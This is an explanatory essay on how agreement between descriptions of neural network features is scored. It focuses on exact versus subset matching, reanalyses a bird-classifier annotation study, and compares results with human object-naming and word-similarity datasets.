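# Scoring agreement between descriptions of neural network features: same meaning versus one covering the other

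## What it means for two descriptions of a unit to agree

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many small numerical parts. Training, rather than a designer, determines what each part does. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network has learned, and they often give a part a short description, such as "dog faces" or "four-digit years", as a guess about what makes it respond. People and language models both write these descriptions, and two describers often choose different words for the same part.

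How well two descriptions agree depends heavily on what researchers count as agreement. Exact match counts a pair as agreeing only if both descriptions mean the same thing. Subset match also accepts pairs in which one description covers the other, as "wing" covers "open wing". *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018) compared the names that five people gave to the image regions behind a bird classifier's decisions. Agreement was 57% under exact match and 98% under subset match.

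### Units and where their descriptions come from

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses *unit* for any smaller part of a network that can have a meaning of its own. The simplest units are single neurons and, in image networks, single channels (one filter applied across the whole picture), but anything that returns one number per input can be a unit. That number is the unit's activation. A unit "fires" on an input when its activation is high or, in some studies, above zero.

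Neurons are awkward things to describe, because many of them fire for several unrelated reasons. A common explanation is that a network stores more features than its internal state has dimensions. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to unpack them: a small additional network that rewrites the internal state as a few active features out of a very long list. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, give the standard form. Write the state as *h*, a list of *d* numbers. The SAE computes

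*z* = *f*(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)  and  *ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

where *z* has many more entries than *h*, and *ĥ* is an attempt to rebuild *h* from them. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the offsets *b* so that *ĥ* lands close to *h* while most entries of *z* stay at zero. Each entry of *z* is one feature, and a feature is a unit like any other, with one activation per input. It comes without a name. The main SAEs that Meng and colleagues work with have about 262,000 features each, for a single layer of a Gemma 3 language model, so naming them by hand is out of the question.

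To describe a unit, researchers usually run a large collection of inputs through the network, keep those that activate the unit most, and have a person or a language model name what they share. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, did this for 20,000 units in seven vision models. For each unit, they took the 15 images with the highest activation, marked the regions where the unit fired, and asked three people what the regions had in common. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, discarded top images that looked unlike the rest, tiled the remainder into one picture, and used GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, to name the common concept. The method is the same for text networks, with excerpts in place of images.

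Top examples show only a unit's strongest activations, which is a known weakness of describing units from them. A unit that fires hardest on golden retrievers may fire moderately on every dog. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which the describing model receives up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the unit's nonzero activation range. If one describer is given only top examples and another is given examples from the whole range, their descriptions can disagree even if each describes its examples correctly.

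Researchers compare descriptions in three situations. When several people describe the same unit, the comparison shows how much a description depends on who writes it. Developers of an automatic method may compare its descriptions with a person's, as Hernandez and colleagues did for units that were not in their system's training data. Both descriptions may also come from automatic methods. Meng and colleagues trained a language model to describe SAE features, then used another model to judge whether each output agreed with the description on Neuronpedia, a public database of such features. In their best configuration, 52.3% to 80.5% of the outputs were judged to agree, depending on the test set. The description used as the standard is called the *reference description*, but it is not necessarily correct. The Neuronpedia references, for example, were themselves inferred from top examples.

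### Descriptions as sets of inputs

Comparing only the words is a poor way to tell whether two descriptions agree, because a word can have several meanings and different words can mean the same thing. Georgiev and Georgiev (2025), in *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking*, give the example of "horse", which has five senses in WordNet, a large lexical database of English: the animal, the gymnast's apparatus, the chess knight, the sawhorse and a body of cavalry. Two people who both write "horse" may therefore mean different things.

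A firmer basis is the *extension* of a description, the set of inputs to which it applies. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, contrast this with the Platonic view that a concept exists independently of its instances. They choose extensions on practical grounds, because interpretability methods find and check descriptions using sets of examples.

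Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had already applied this approach to text, treating a description as picking out a set of strings. The set for "years between 2000 and 2003" includes "2000" and "2003" but also "the year before 2002". The set is infinite, so in practice they test a finite sample of it. They also had to decide whether "between" includes the end points, since the English is ambiguous. Readers supply the extension when they interpret a description, so two readers may supply different ones.

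Given extensions *A* and *B*, neither of them empty, there are four ways for them to stand to each other.

| Relation | In terms of sets | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | *A* and *B* have the same members | "sofa" and "couch" |
| One inside the other | all of *A* is in *B*, and *B* has more | "poodle" and "dog" |
| Partly overlapping | some members in common, some outside on each side | "red things" and "cars" |
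| Disjoint | no members in common | "poodle" and "beagle" |

Pairs like "poodle" and "beagle" are *co-hyponyms*, different kinds of the same thing.

Whether these relations hold depends on which inputs are considered. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Over those six, "bird" and "flamingo" have the same extension, although they are not synonyms. The relations also depend on what counts as one input. "Poodle" and "beagle" are disjoint if each input is an image patch showing one animal, but if each input is a whole photograph, a photograph of a poodle next to a beagle belongs to both extensions.

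Equivalence is symmetric, so if "sofa" means the same as "couch", then "couch" means the same as "sofa". Subsumption is asymmetric, because one description applies to everything the other applies to and more. WordNet records this relation with the formula "An X is a kind of Y", where the order matters. A poodle is a kind of dog, but a dog is not a kind of poodle.

Subset match accepts a pair if either description covers the other, regardless of which is wider. As a result, two descriptions can both match a third without matching each other, as "poodle" and "beagle" both match "dog". Very wide descriptions also match nearly everything. Every noun in WordNet falls under "entity", so a describer who wrote "entity" for every unit would subset-match anyone who answered with a noun.

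### Three senses of "covers"

So far, "covers" has meant that the narrower description names a *kind* of what the wider one names. Scorers also use "covers" for parts and lists, where the sets are related differently.

An eye is *part of* a head, not a kind of head. If the inputs are whole photographs of birds, nearly every picture that shows an eye also shows a head, so the extension of "eye" falls inside that of "head", much as "poodle" falls inside "dog". The extensions may be disjoint if the inputs are marked regions, because a patch that contains only an eye does not show a head. People switch between these readings. In the bird study, one annotator's "Eye" group matched groups that another had called "Head", "Eye" and "Head and Wing". Hamidi-Haines and colleagues suggest that some annotators name a region after its brightest spot while others also consider the dimmer area around it.

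A description can also be a list. "Wing or eye" covers "wing" because it applies to everything "wing" applies to, and to eyes as well. Such lists are natural when a unit fires for unrelated reasons, and Oikarinen and colleagues allow "water OR river" as a single concept. Lists joined by "and" are ambiguous. People write "wing and eye" when they mean either one, but in the bird study the name "Wing and Eye" was used for regions that included the eye together with parts of the wing. In that sense it is narrower than "wing", so "wing" covers it. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues count "Wing" against "Wing and Eye" as a subset match, as they do "Open Wing" against "Wing". Since subset match ignores direction, the score is the same on either reading.

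Describing a unit as "poodle" rather than "dog" changes the level of generality, whereas describing it as "wing" rather than "wing or eye" leaves out a whole trigger, and a reader of "wing" could not guess that eyes were missing. The two cases probably do not deserve equal credit.

### Precision and recall

The inputs on which a unit fires form a set too, so a description can stand in any of the four relations to the unit itself. Two fractions measure the fit. Let *D* be the extension of the description and *U* the set of inputs on which the unit fires. Then

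precision = (inputs in both *D* and *U*) / (inputs in *D*)

recall = (inputs in both *D* and *U*) / (inputs in *U*)

Precision is the share of the description's inputs on which the unit fires, and recall is the share of the unit's firings that the description covers. Some papers swap these terms. For example, Zhang and colleagues use "recall" for the share of a human concept that the unit captures, which is precision as defined here.

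In the six-image example, Oikarinen and colleagues suppose a unit that fires on pets, so on the two dogs and the cat.

| Description | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 |

A description that is too specific loses recall, and one that is too generic loses precision. The same table shows that agreement between descriptions is only loosely related to how well they fit the unit. "Dog" and "cat" both have perfect precision, but they are disjoint, so they fail both exact match and subset match. Two describers who both write "animal" agree perfectly, but the unit doesn't respond to half the images that "animal" covers. "Dog" and "animal" pass subset match even though "dog" is too specific and "animal" is too generic.

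Real units fit their descriptions less neatly than the pet unit. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the descriptions with the best automatic scores that GPT-4 had written for neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. Zhang and colleagues started with the letters of the alphabet and searched 36 SAEs for units that matched them. For each letter, they looked for the most selective unit that still fired on 70% of the word fragments beginning with that letter. In only 5% of cases did the unit fire on roughly the same set of fragments as those beginning with the letter. Most of the units also fired on other fragments. The one for "b", for example, fired on "getBean" and "listBox". "Begins with b" would therefore have fair precision for that unit and poorer recall, and two people shown only examples beginning with "b" could easily both write it.

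### What a high score might be evidence for

Readers might take a high agreement score to mean that the words match, that the describers saw the same pattern, or that the descriptions are true of the unit. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

A competent judge can compare the meanings of two descriptions from their text, without examining the network. One feature in the study by Meng and colleagues has the Neuronpedia description "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while their own system produced "forever". The two are not equivalent. The judge must decide whether the longer one covers the shorter, which depends on whether a single adverb can fall under a family of states. Some pairs will also match by chance, so careful scorers correct for this.

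Describers' words are only indirect evidence of whether they saw the same pattern. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues had people sort marked regions into groups as well as name them, so they could compare the groups separately from the names. This comparison can show that "beak" and "nose" are two words for one thing. The idea of a shared pattern may not apply to automatic methods at all. The system that produced "forever" was trained on thousands of Neuronpedia descriptions of other features, and it describes a feature from its direction in the network's internal space, without looking at any examples. It may agree with Neuronpedia partly because it has learned what Neuronpedia descriptions are usually like, including their mistakes. Meng and colleagues state that agreement with the references does not establish correctness.

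A description is true of a unit, or *accurate*, to the extent that it predicts the unit's behaviour on inputs that weren't used to write it. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of SAE features alongside passages of text and judged whether each feature would fire. Their pooled answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, with three misses and no false alarms. This is direct evidence of accuracy, but the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so it is weak evidence about typical features.

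How hard such a test is depends on the inputs. Almost any description of a dog unit will pass a test against random pictures. Hoang and colleagues generate images of co-hyponyms, testing "golden retriever" against other breeds, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a set of harder negatives, texts on which a similar feature fires and the one under test does not. For the "forever" feature, Meng and colleagues report that the most strongly activating word is consistently "forever", which favours the narrower description. To settle the question, someone would have to run sentences containing "eternal" and "enduring" through the network and see whether the feature fires.

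## The bird-classifier study that scored exact and subset matches

The scores of 57% and 98% come from a small study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues at Oregon State University, who mainly wanted to explain an image classifier's decisions in ordinary words. An explanation might show, for example, that the classifier recognises one species almost entirely by the eye. People chose the words freely, so a different person might have produced a different explanation. Comparing the names they chose was one way to check this.

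### What the annotators grouped and named

The classifier is a convolutional network that tells apart 200 kinds of bird. Its second-to-last layer produces 4,096 values per image, far too many to go through by hand. For each of 12 species, the researchers trained a small extra network that reduces those values to five "X-features", the units of this study, and rebuilds the classifier's score for that species as a weighted sum of the five. Accuracy was the same as the original network's for 11 species and slightly higher for the twelfth.

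For each photograph, each X-feature yields an *activation map*, a heat map of the region that drives the feature. Many of these maps barely affect the decision, so for each photograph the researchers kept only the smallest set of features that supplied at least 90% of the positive part of the score. That left between 73 maps (Northern Fulmar) and 170 (Common Tern) per species, and 1,502 across all 12 species.

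Five annotators then grouped the maps one species at a time, seeing all of a species' maps together but not which X-feature each came from. They could create, merge and name groups as they liked, move maps between groups, and leave maps out. The instructions ruled out groups that fitted only one or two images, and the researchers deleted the few groups of fewer than three that some annotators made anyway. Most of the names are bird parts, such as "crown", "throat" and "close wing", though a few are unusual, such as "end of the white body".

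For most species, annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed. They tended to skip the same ones, often maps that highlighted the edge of the picture or a vague patch of background. The most common outcome was that all five people named a map, and the second most common was that nobody did. All the scores below therefore exclude most of the maps that people found hard to interpret.

The annotators named groups of maps, and these groups correspond only loosely to X-features. To measure this, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues found the group that held the largest number of each X-feature's maps. Averaged over annotators, only 37% of the named maps for the Common Tern were in their X-feature's main group. The highest figure for any species was 77%, for the Red-winged Blackbird. The reverse measure, the share of maps that came from their group's main X-feature, was higher, at 59% to 90%.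 A single X-feature's maps were thus usually spread over several named groups. Naming an X-feature itself would have required describing the whole mixture, which is probably harder than what these annotators did.

### Matching one person's groups to another's

Before comparing the names two annotators gave their groups, the researchers had to decide which groups to pair. One annotator might have five groups for a species and another seven, in no particular order. The researchers ignored the names and paired the groups using only the maps, with a method from *Comparing two clusterings using matchings between clusters of clusters* (Cazals, Mazauric and colleagues, 2017).

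1. Put one annotator's groups on the left and the other's on the right.
2. Draw a link between a left group and a right group if they have any maps in common. The weight of the link is the number of shared maps.
3. Choose which links to keep, so that the total weight is as large as possible without breaking a limit called *D*.

The limit *D* is the maximum number of links between any two groups that remain connected. With *D* = 1, each group can keep at most one link, so the result is a one-to-one matching. With *D* = 2, one person's group can stay linked to several of another's, as when "wing" corresponds to "open wing" and "closed wing". Either person's group can be the one that is split, but the smaller groups cannot be split again.

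The 2019 workshop version by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues includes a real example. Annotator A had the groups "Wing" (34 maps), "Eye" (13), "Beak" (12), "Head" (5) and "Head & wing" (5). Annotator B had "Open Wing" (28), "Eye" (20), "Nose" (7), "Beak" (4) and "Lower body" (4). Eight links join the two sets, with a total weight of 56, the number of maps that both annotators named. The best one-to-one matching keeps three of these links.

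| A's group | B's group | Shared maps | Exact match | Subset match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | Open Wing | 23 | no | yes |
| Eye | Eye | 12 | yes | yes |
| Beak | Nose | 7 | yes | yes |

Agreement between two people's groups is the weight of the links kept divided by the number of maps that both people named, here 42/56, or 0.75. Allowing splits adds four small links. B's "Eye" can now cover A's "Head" and "Head & wing" as well as A's "Eye", A's "Wing" covers B's "Lower body", and A's "Beak" covers B's "Beak". This raises agreement to 54/56, or 0.96. The last link, worth two maps, is left out because it would join two of these clusters into a longer chain.

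Across all species and pairs of annotators, agreement averaged 0.78 with one-to-one matching and 0.91 with splits allowed. Allowing splits cannot lower the score, because every one-to-one matching is still permitted. With one-to-one matching, species averages ranged from 0.69 for the Mallard and the Common Tern to 0.96 for the Red-winged Blackbird. So people mostly divided the maps in similar ways, and much of the remaining difference came from one person splitting what another had grouped together.

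### Scoring the names

The researchers looked at the words only after this matching, then scored each linked pair under both rules. "Beak" and "nose" passed as an exact match. "Tail" and "Wing" failed both tests, as did names too vague to place, such as "multiple parts captured". The score for a pair of annotators is the total weight of the links that pass, divided by the total weight of all links in the matching.

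In the example above, the exact score is (12 + 7)/42, or 0.45, and the subset score is 42/42, or 1. If B had written "Wing" instead of "Open Wing", both scores would have been 1. Because the score is weighted by shared maps, the name of the largest group can affect it more than the names of all the other groups combined.

Across the 12 species, exact match averaged 0.57 with one-to-one matching and 0.53 with splits. Subset match averaged 0.978 with one-to-one matching and 0.971 with splits. These averages weight each species equally, so the Northern Fulmar, with 73 maps, counts as much as the Common Tern, with 170. The table gives the one-to-one results from Hamidi-Haines and colleagues, with the lowest and highest scores for any pair of annotators in brackets.

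| Species | Exact match | Subset match |
|---|---|---|
| Laysan Albatross | 0.65 (0.45–0.92) | 0.99 (0.90–1) |
| Crested Auklet | 0.91 (0.84–1) | 0.97 (0.90–1) |
| Brewer Blackbird | 0.56 (0–1) | 0.98 (0.92–1) |
| Red-winged Blackbird | 0.98 (0.92–1) | 0.99 (0.97–1) |
| Northern Fulmar | 0.64 (0.15–1) | 1 (1–1) |
| Green Jay | 0.37 (0.19–0.93) | 1 (1–1) |
| Mallard | 0.61 (0.20–0.89) | 0.99 (0.92–1) |
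| Black Tern | 0.49 (0.09–0.96) | 0.99 (0.96–1) |
| Common Tern | 0.57 (0.06–0.97) | 1 (0.98–1) |
| Elegant Tern | 0.43 (0.12–0.92) | 1 (1–1) |
| Green-tailed Towhee | 0.30 (0–0.62) | 0.94 (0.37–1) |
| Black-capped Vireo | 0.35 (0–1) | 0.88 (0.59–1) |

The exact scores vary widely. For the Brewer Blackbird, one pair of annotators had no equivalent names, while another pair had only equivalent names. The weighting helps explain this variation. For the Black-capped Vireo, one annotator's "eye" group alone explained 88% of the photographs. If a second annotator had called that group "head", their exact score would have been close to zero, even if all their other names agreed.

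Hamidi-Haines and colleagues concluded that the names' meanings are not exactly consistent between annotators and "should not be trusted", whereas subsumption, where one name covers another, seems to hold more consistently.

### Does subsumption hold more consistently?

The subset score includes the exact matches, so it can never be lower than the exact score, and only the size of the gap between them is informative. The Red-winged Blackbird row shows this overlap, because its scores of 0.98 and 0.99 add up to more than 1 and so can't be separate shares of the same total. In matched groups, about 57% of the shared maps had equivalent names, another 41% had names of which one covered the other, and about 2% had names that met neither criterion.

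Strict subsumption was no more consistent across pairs of annotators than synonymy. For the Northern Fulmar, every pair had a subset score of 1, which includes exact matches. Their exact scores ranged from 0.15 to 1, so the share of maps whose names stood in a strict subset relation must have ranged from 0.85 down to 0. The constant total shows that annotators rarely gave incompatible names, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show that people reliably produce names that subsume one another.

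The scores also cover only groups that the maps had already matched. If two people divided up a species so differently that some of their groups had no match, the names of those groups were never compared. The aim was to test whether people who pick out the same thing use compatible words for it, and matching on maps alone kept the names from influencing which pairs were compared. But this means the scores don't measure overall agreement. With one-to-one matching, about 22% of the maps that both people had named fell outside the matched links. Counting those maps as disagreements would bring exact match to roughly 44% and subset match to roughly 76% (multiplying the averages, which is only approximate). With splits allowed, the same calculation gives about 48% and 88%.

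#### A small vocabulary and no baseline

The annotators were naming regions of birds, and the vocabulary for bird parts is limited. Some pairs of names would therefore match by chance, and more would match under the looser subset rule. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues report no baseline for this, such as the scores after shuffling the names among the groups.

In the example of A and B, five names on each side make 25 possible pairs. Three pairs (12%) are exact matches by the study's standards. Five (20%) are subset matches if "Head & wing" covers "Open Wing", and 11 (44%) are if a head also covers its eyes and beak. A pair picked at random from this example would match at these rates, though a proper correction for chance would also account for how often people use each name. Even 44% is far below the 98% subset score, so the small vocabulary is unlikely to explain that score by itself. But because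 chance matches are more common under the subset rule, the raw gap between 57% and 98% overstates how much more real agreement that rule picks up.

The result may also depend on the choice of birds. Wings, heads and eyes are easy to see, and everyone knows the words for them. There is no such ready list of words for a language model unit that fires on hedged promises or on closing brackets in a particular programming language. Two people could easily write descriptions of such a unit that only partly overlap, and those descriptions would fail both the exact and subset rules.

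#### Who decided what the names meant

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues do not say who decided that "beak" and "nose" are equivalent and that "Eye and beak" and "Body" are incompatible, or how many people were involved. They also report no check by a second judge. This matters most for exact match, where a stricter or more lenient judge could change the score substantially.

The study's example of synonymy is doubtful. B had separate groups called "Nose" and "Beak", so the two words evidently meant different things to B. The matching paired B's "Nose" with A's "Beak" because those groups shared more maps. A judge who knew only the words would call them synonyms for a bird's bill, but might not after seeing B's full list.

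Later evidence from a similar task suggests that such judgements vary. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), people wrote descriptions of groups of images, and two annotators marked which pairs of descriptions were synonymous. Of 120 possible pairs, the annotators marked 48 as synonyms and disagreed about 22, or 18% of all pairs. The 48 seem to include every pair that either annotator marked, in which case they disagreed about nearly half of them. These descriptions were longer than "wing" or "eye", so they were presumably harder to judge. Still, without any reported check on its judgements, the bird-classifier study's exact score of 57% is weakly supported.

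#### Impossible standard deviations

Another problem with the table of name scores is that the ± values after the averages are too large. A reader would take them for standard deviations, as in the study's table of group agreement. The exact score is 0.56 ± 1.18 for the Brewer Blackbird and 0.64 ± 1.23 for the Northern Fulmar, but scores between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of only about 0.5, even if half the pairs score 0 and half score 1. The values are in the original PDF, so they are not a copying error in a later version. The 2019 workshop version doesn't correct them because it leaves out the name scores.

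The ± values are probably sums of squared deviations that were not divided by the number of pairs. The subset scores for the Green-tailed Towhee support this. Five annotators make ten pairs, and their average score was 0.94, with a low of 0.37. Since no pair can score above 1, the other nine must all have scored at or very near 1. The standard deviation of those ten scores is about 0.19, but the sum of their squared deviations is 0.36, the value printed after the ±.

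The same explanation fits other entries, including some where the printed value is too small. The Laysan Albatross has a subset score of 0.99 ± 0.01, but its lowest pair scored 0.90, which alone requires a standard deviation of more than 0.02. If this explanation is right, the actual standard deviation is the square root of one-tenth of the printed value. For exact match, that gives about 0.17 to 0.35 for ten of the species and 0.06 or less for the Crested Auklet and Red-winged Blackbird. For subset match, it gives about 0.19 for the Towhee, 0.18 for the Vireo and no more than about 0.04 for any other species.

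Only the original data could confirm this reconstruction. If it is right, the mistake is harmless, because it doesn't affect the averages, minimums or maximums, and exact match still varies far more than subset match in the corrected values. The global averages do follow from the species averages in the table.

### What survives

The best-supported result is that annotators who had grouped mostly the same maps together hardly ever gave them contradictory names. In ten of the 12 species, no pair of annotators had a subset score below 0.90 with one-to-one matching, or below 0.87 with splits. The missing baseline weakens this result somewhat, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such high scores in ten species.

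The Towhee and the Vireo are the exceptions. The Towhee's low minimum comes from a single pair of people, because the other nine pairs agreed almost perfectly under the subset rule. The Vireo's lowest pair scored 0.59, which could not pull the average down to 0.88 alone, so at least three of the ten pairs must have fallen well short of perfect agreement. One annotator who chose unusual names would be enough to cause this, since each annotator takes part in four pairs. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues do not list the names that failed for either species, so the cause could also be vague names or real disagreement about what the maps showed.

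People also very likely differ in how broad a name they choose. The study's examples include pairs like "Wing" and "Open Wing", which are clearly not synonyms. The exact scores are less certain because they depend on judgements with no reported check, so the true figure could be 57%, 45% or 70%.

The warning that names "should not be trusted" therefore needs some qualification. If one of these groups is named "wing", a reader can be fairly confident that another annotator would also have mentioned a wing, or something that includes one. But the reader can't tell whether the group contains every sort of wing or only open ones. The name is often good enough for a rough summary of what the classifier looks at, but not for predicting when a unit will fire.

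### Later work

The paired scores do not seem to have become common, even in other work by the group that introduced them. The workshop version keeps the agreement between groups but drops the comparison of names and the conclusion drawn from it, without giving a reason. The group's follow-up, *User-guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2021), includes a user study on two recognition tasks. Its abstract reports significant agreement among the participants' concepts but does not mention separate exact and subset scores.

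A short literature search turned up no later study of units that reports both exact and subset matches, which is only weak evidence that none exists. One of the closest candidates, *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, studies groups of images instead of units and asked its judges only about synonymy. The judges' instructions explicitly rule out counting subset pairs as synonyms. For example, "a photo of children eating broccoli" is not a synonym of "photos of broccoli and small children", because some images fit only the second.

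*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* collected descriptions from three people for each unit, on a far larger scale than the bird study. Workers were told that the marked regions "might show several different things" and had to summarise them in one sentence, whereas the bird annotators could sort such mixtures into separate groups. The paper reports agreement as an average BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are. This average doesn't show how many pairs were equivalent and in how many one description was just broader than the other. Finding out whether the gap between 57% and 98% would appear for ordinary units would require judging the descriptions pair by pair.

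## How consistently people choose names and judge how names relate

Research on how people name ordinary things helps show whether the bird-classifier scores (57% exact, 98% subset) are unusual. Choosing a name and judging how two names relate are different tasks, and people may be better at one than the other. For example, one person may always say "sofa" and another "couch", but both may immediately agree that the words mean the same thing.

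### How often people choose the same name

People often choose different words for the same thing. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied the words people spontaneously use in five areas where computer users have to type the right term. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20, so a program that recognised only one person's favourite word would fail for another person at least 80% of the time. An earlier article by the same four researchers, which Durusau quotes on his blog *Another Word For It*, reported a figure of 10% to 20% for random pairs of people. To address the problem, the researchers had programs accept many alternative words, which increased success rates by a factor of three to five.

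People agree more about everyday objects in pictures. For *Object Naming in Language and Vision*, Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda (2020) built ManyNames, a collection of names for objects in 25,315 photographs. The objects included animals and plants, buildings, clothing, food, household objects, people and vehicles. About 36 people per photograph typed the first name that came to mind for an object marked with a red box. Over 90% of the objects received more than one name, and the average was 5.7, but usually one name was clearly the favourite. For one photograph of a cake, 53% of people wrote "cake", 19% wrote "food", and the rest chose names such as "bread", "burger" and "dessert". In an older psychological study, 83% wrote "cake" for a line drawing. From these percentages, two people chosen at random would give the same name about a third of the time for the photograph and at least 69% of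 the time for the drawing.

These figures count only identical words, while exact match also counts synonyms, so they are not directly comparable with the bird study's 57%. They do show that how often people agree depends heavily on what they are naming.

#### Different names or different objects

Two people may give different names because they are looking at different things. To check for this, Silberer, Zarrieß and colleagues (2020), in *Humans Meet Models on Object Naming*, showed ManyNames pictures and the names collected for them to new workers, three per picture. The workers judged whether each name suited the object in the box, and whether people who gave two different names had probably meant the same object. The researchers excluded objects that everyone had named identically and names that only one person had given.

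In one photograph, the box contained a polar bear and a ball. The answers were "bear" (16 people), "polar bear" (6), "ball" (5), "animal" (3) and "dog" (3). Those 33 answers make 528 pairs, which divide as follows.

| Relation between the two answers | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 151 | 29% |
| Both correct for the bear, one broader than the other | 162 | 31% |
| One person named the ball and the other an animal | 140 | 27% |
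| One person mistook the bear for a dog and the other did not | 75 | 14% |

Exact match would be 29% and subset match 61%. The subset score includes nine pairs of "dog" and "animal", which count as matches because a dog is a kind of animal, even though the person who said "dog" had misidentified the bear.

Silberer and colleagues chose that picture to illustrate errors, which are less common in the collection as a whole. For 91% of answers, all three workers judged that the answer referred to the same object as the most frequent name. For 6%, all three judged that it referred to a different object, and they split on the remaining 3%. The 91% appears to include answers that gave the most frequent name itself. If so, different objects account for more than 6% of the answers that gave another name. If three quarters of all answers gave the most frequent name, the 6% would be about a quarter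 of the rest.

The average number of names per object supports this, falling from roughly three before the check (probably because names given only once were not counted) to 2.2 afterwards. Excluding the most frequent name, the number of alternatives fell from about two to 1.2, so around 40% of the alternative names were mistakes or referred to something else. Few people had given those names, so they make up a much smaller share of the answers.

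These checks don't sort the valid alternatives into synonyms and broader or narrower names. Silberer and colleagues do report tentative evidence, from the original, unchecked answers, that differences in generality are not the most common kind of variation. Some of the other variation must have been errors, such as "ball" for the bear, but some was valid. For example, "dessert" classifies an object by its place in a meal, while "cake" classifies the same object by what it is. Food has many such overlapping categories, and the same item can be both a vegetable and a snack. Pairs like these can fail both exact match and subset match even when both names are right.

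### The preferred level of naming

An object can have names that differ in generality, such as "animal", "dog" and "poodle". Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people usually prefer a middle level, called the basic level. For example, people say "bird" or "car" more readily than the broader "animal" or "vehicle" or the narrower "sparrow" or "convertible".

This preference should make names agree more often, because people who could have chosen any level tend to choose the same one. But Silberer and colleagues describe two things that shift the preference, how typical the object is and what else is present. People usually call a penguin "penguin" and not "bird", because it is an unusual bird. "Dog" is enough when there is only one dog, but a speaker who has to pick out one of several may need "beagle" or "rottweiler".

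The preferred level also varies between pictures of the same kind of thing. For one photograph of a duck in ManyNames, 27 people wrote "bird", eight wrote "duck" and one wrote "chicken". For another duck, 33 wrote "duck" and three wrote "bird". Across all pairs of answers, exact match is 60% for the first duck and 84% for the second, while subset match is 99% and 100%. The gap between exact and subset match for the first duck is almost the same as in the bird-classifier study, and arises because some people wrote "bird" and others "duck".

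One photograph isn't enough to show that the bird-classifier scores have the same cause, but those annotators saw many heat maps at once and grouped them freely, which would also have encouraged names at different levels of generality. Someone who put every wing in one group had no reason to write more than "wing", while someone who separated spread wings from folded ones needed two names. Similarly, someone who sees one unit that fires on dogs will probably write "dogs", but after seeing five such units in a row, they may look for what distinguishes them and write "dogs with long ears". Studies that compare descriptions should therefore report what else each describer saw.

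### Judging how two given names relate

The bird study concluded that subsumption holds more consistently than synonymy. Two large collections of human ratings seem to offer a test of this conclusion. In one, people rated how similar two words are, and in the second, they rated whether one word is a type of the other.

*SimLex-999* (2014), by Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, explains similarity to raters through synonyms such as "cup" and "mug". It taught them to give low scores to words that are related but name different kinds of thing, such as "car" and "tyre". *HyperLex* (2016), by Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, asked raters "Is X a type of Y?" and had them answer on a scale, because some members of a category are more typical or more clearly members than others. Both papers measure agreement between raters with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two people rank the word pairs in the same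 order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

| | SimLex-999 | HyperLex |
|---|---|---|
| What raters judged | how similar X and Y are | how far X is a type of Y |
| Scale | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 |
| Word pairs | 999 | 2,616 |
| Accepted raters per pair | at least 36 | at least 10 |
| Average correlation between two raters | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Average correlation of one rater with the mean of the others | 0.78 | 0.86 |

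Raters clearly agreed more in HyperLex, but there are several reasons to doubt that this means "is a type of" is easier to judge than similarity.

The HyperLex figure covers more than subsumption, because Vulić and colleagues also included synonyms, opposites, parts and wholes, co-hyponyms, unrelated words, and type-of pairs in reverse order. Agreement was between 0.84 and 0.87 for every group, including 0.86 for synonyms, so raters were no more consistent on pairs where one word covers the other than on the others. This uniformity is a little odd because unrelated pairs had an average rating of only 0.85 out of 10. Most of their ratings must have been close to zero, which leaves little difference in ranking for raters to agree on.

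The choice of word pairs also made the HyperLex ranking easier. In SimLex-999, people associate the two words with each other in 900 of the 999 pairs, so raters had to make many fine distinctions. HyperLex has clearer cases at both ends of the scale. Its developers and two other native speakers also checked the relation between the words beforehand and dropped pairs on which most of them did not agree, which removed some of the cases on which raters would have been most likely to differ.

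Similarity ratings can be more consistent than those in SimLex-999. *Introducing two Vietnamese Datasets for Evaluating Semantic Models of (Dis-)Similarity and Relatedness* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.79 between pairs of raters and 0.86 between each rater and the mean. The Swedish collection *SuperSim* (2021) has 0.67 for similarity, the same as SimLex-999. Agreement also depends on which raters are kept. *Multi-SimLex* (2020) repeatedly removes the rater who agrees least with the others, as long as more than ten remain and this keeps raising the lowest agreement score. SimLex-999 also excluded people partly for low agreement, whereas HyperLex excluded people who rated the same pair differently when it appeared twice or whose answers looked careless.

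These comparisons don't show that people judge subsumption more reliably than synonymy. A fair test would have the same raters judge the same pairs for both.

#### From ratings to yes or no

A scorer of descriptions has to put each pair into a category, which neither collection quite tests. Suppose one rater gives three pairs scores of 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 4, 5 and 6. Their rankings are identical, so their rank correlation is 1. But if a score of 4 or more counts as "covers", they disagree about the first pair.

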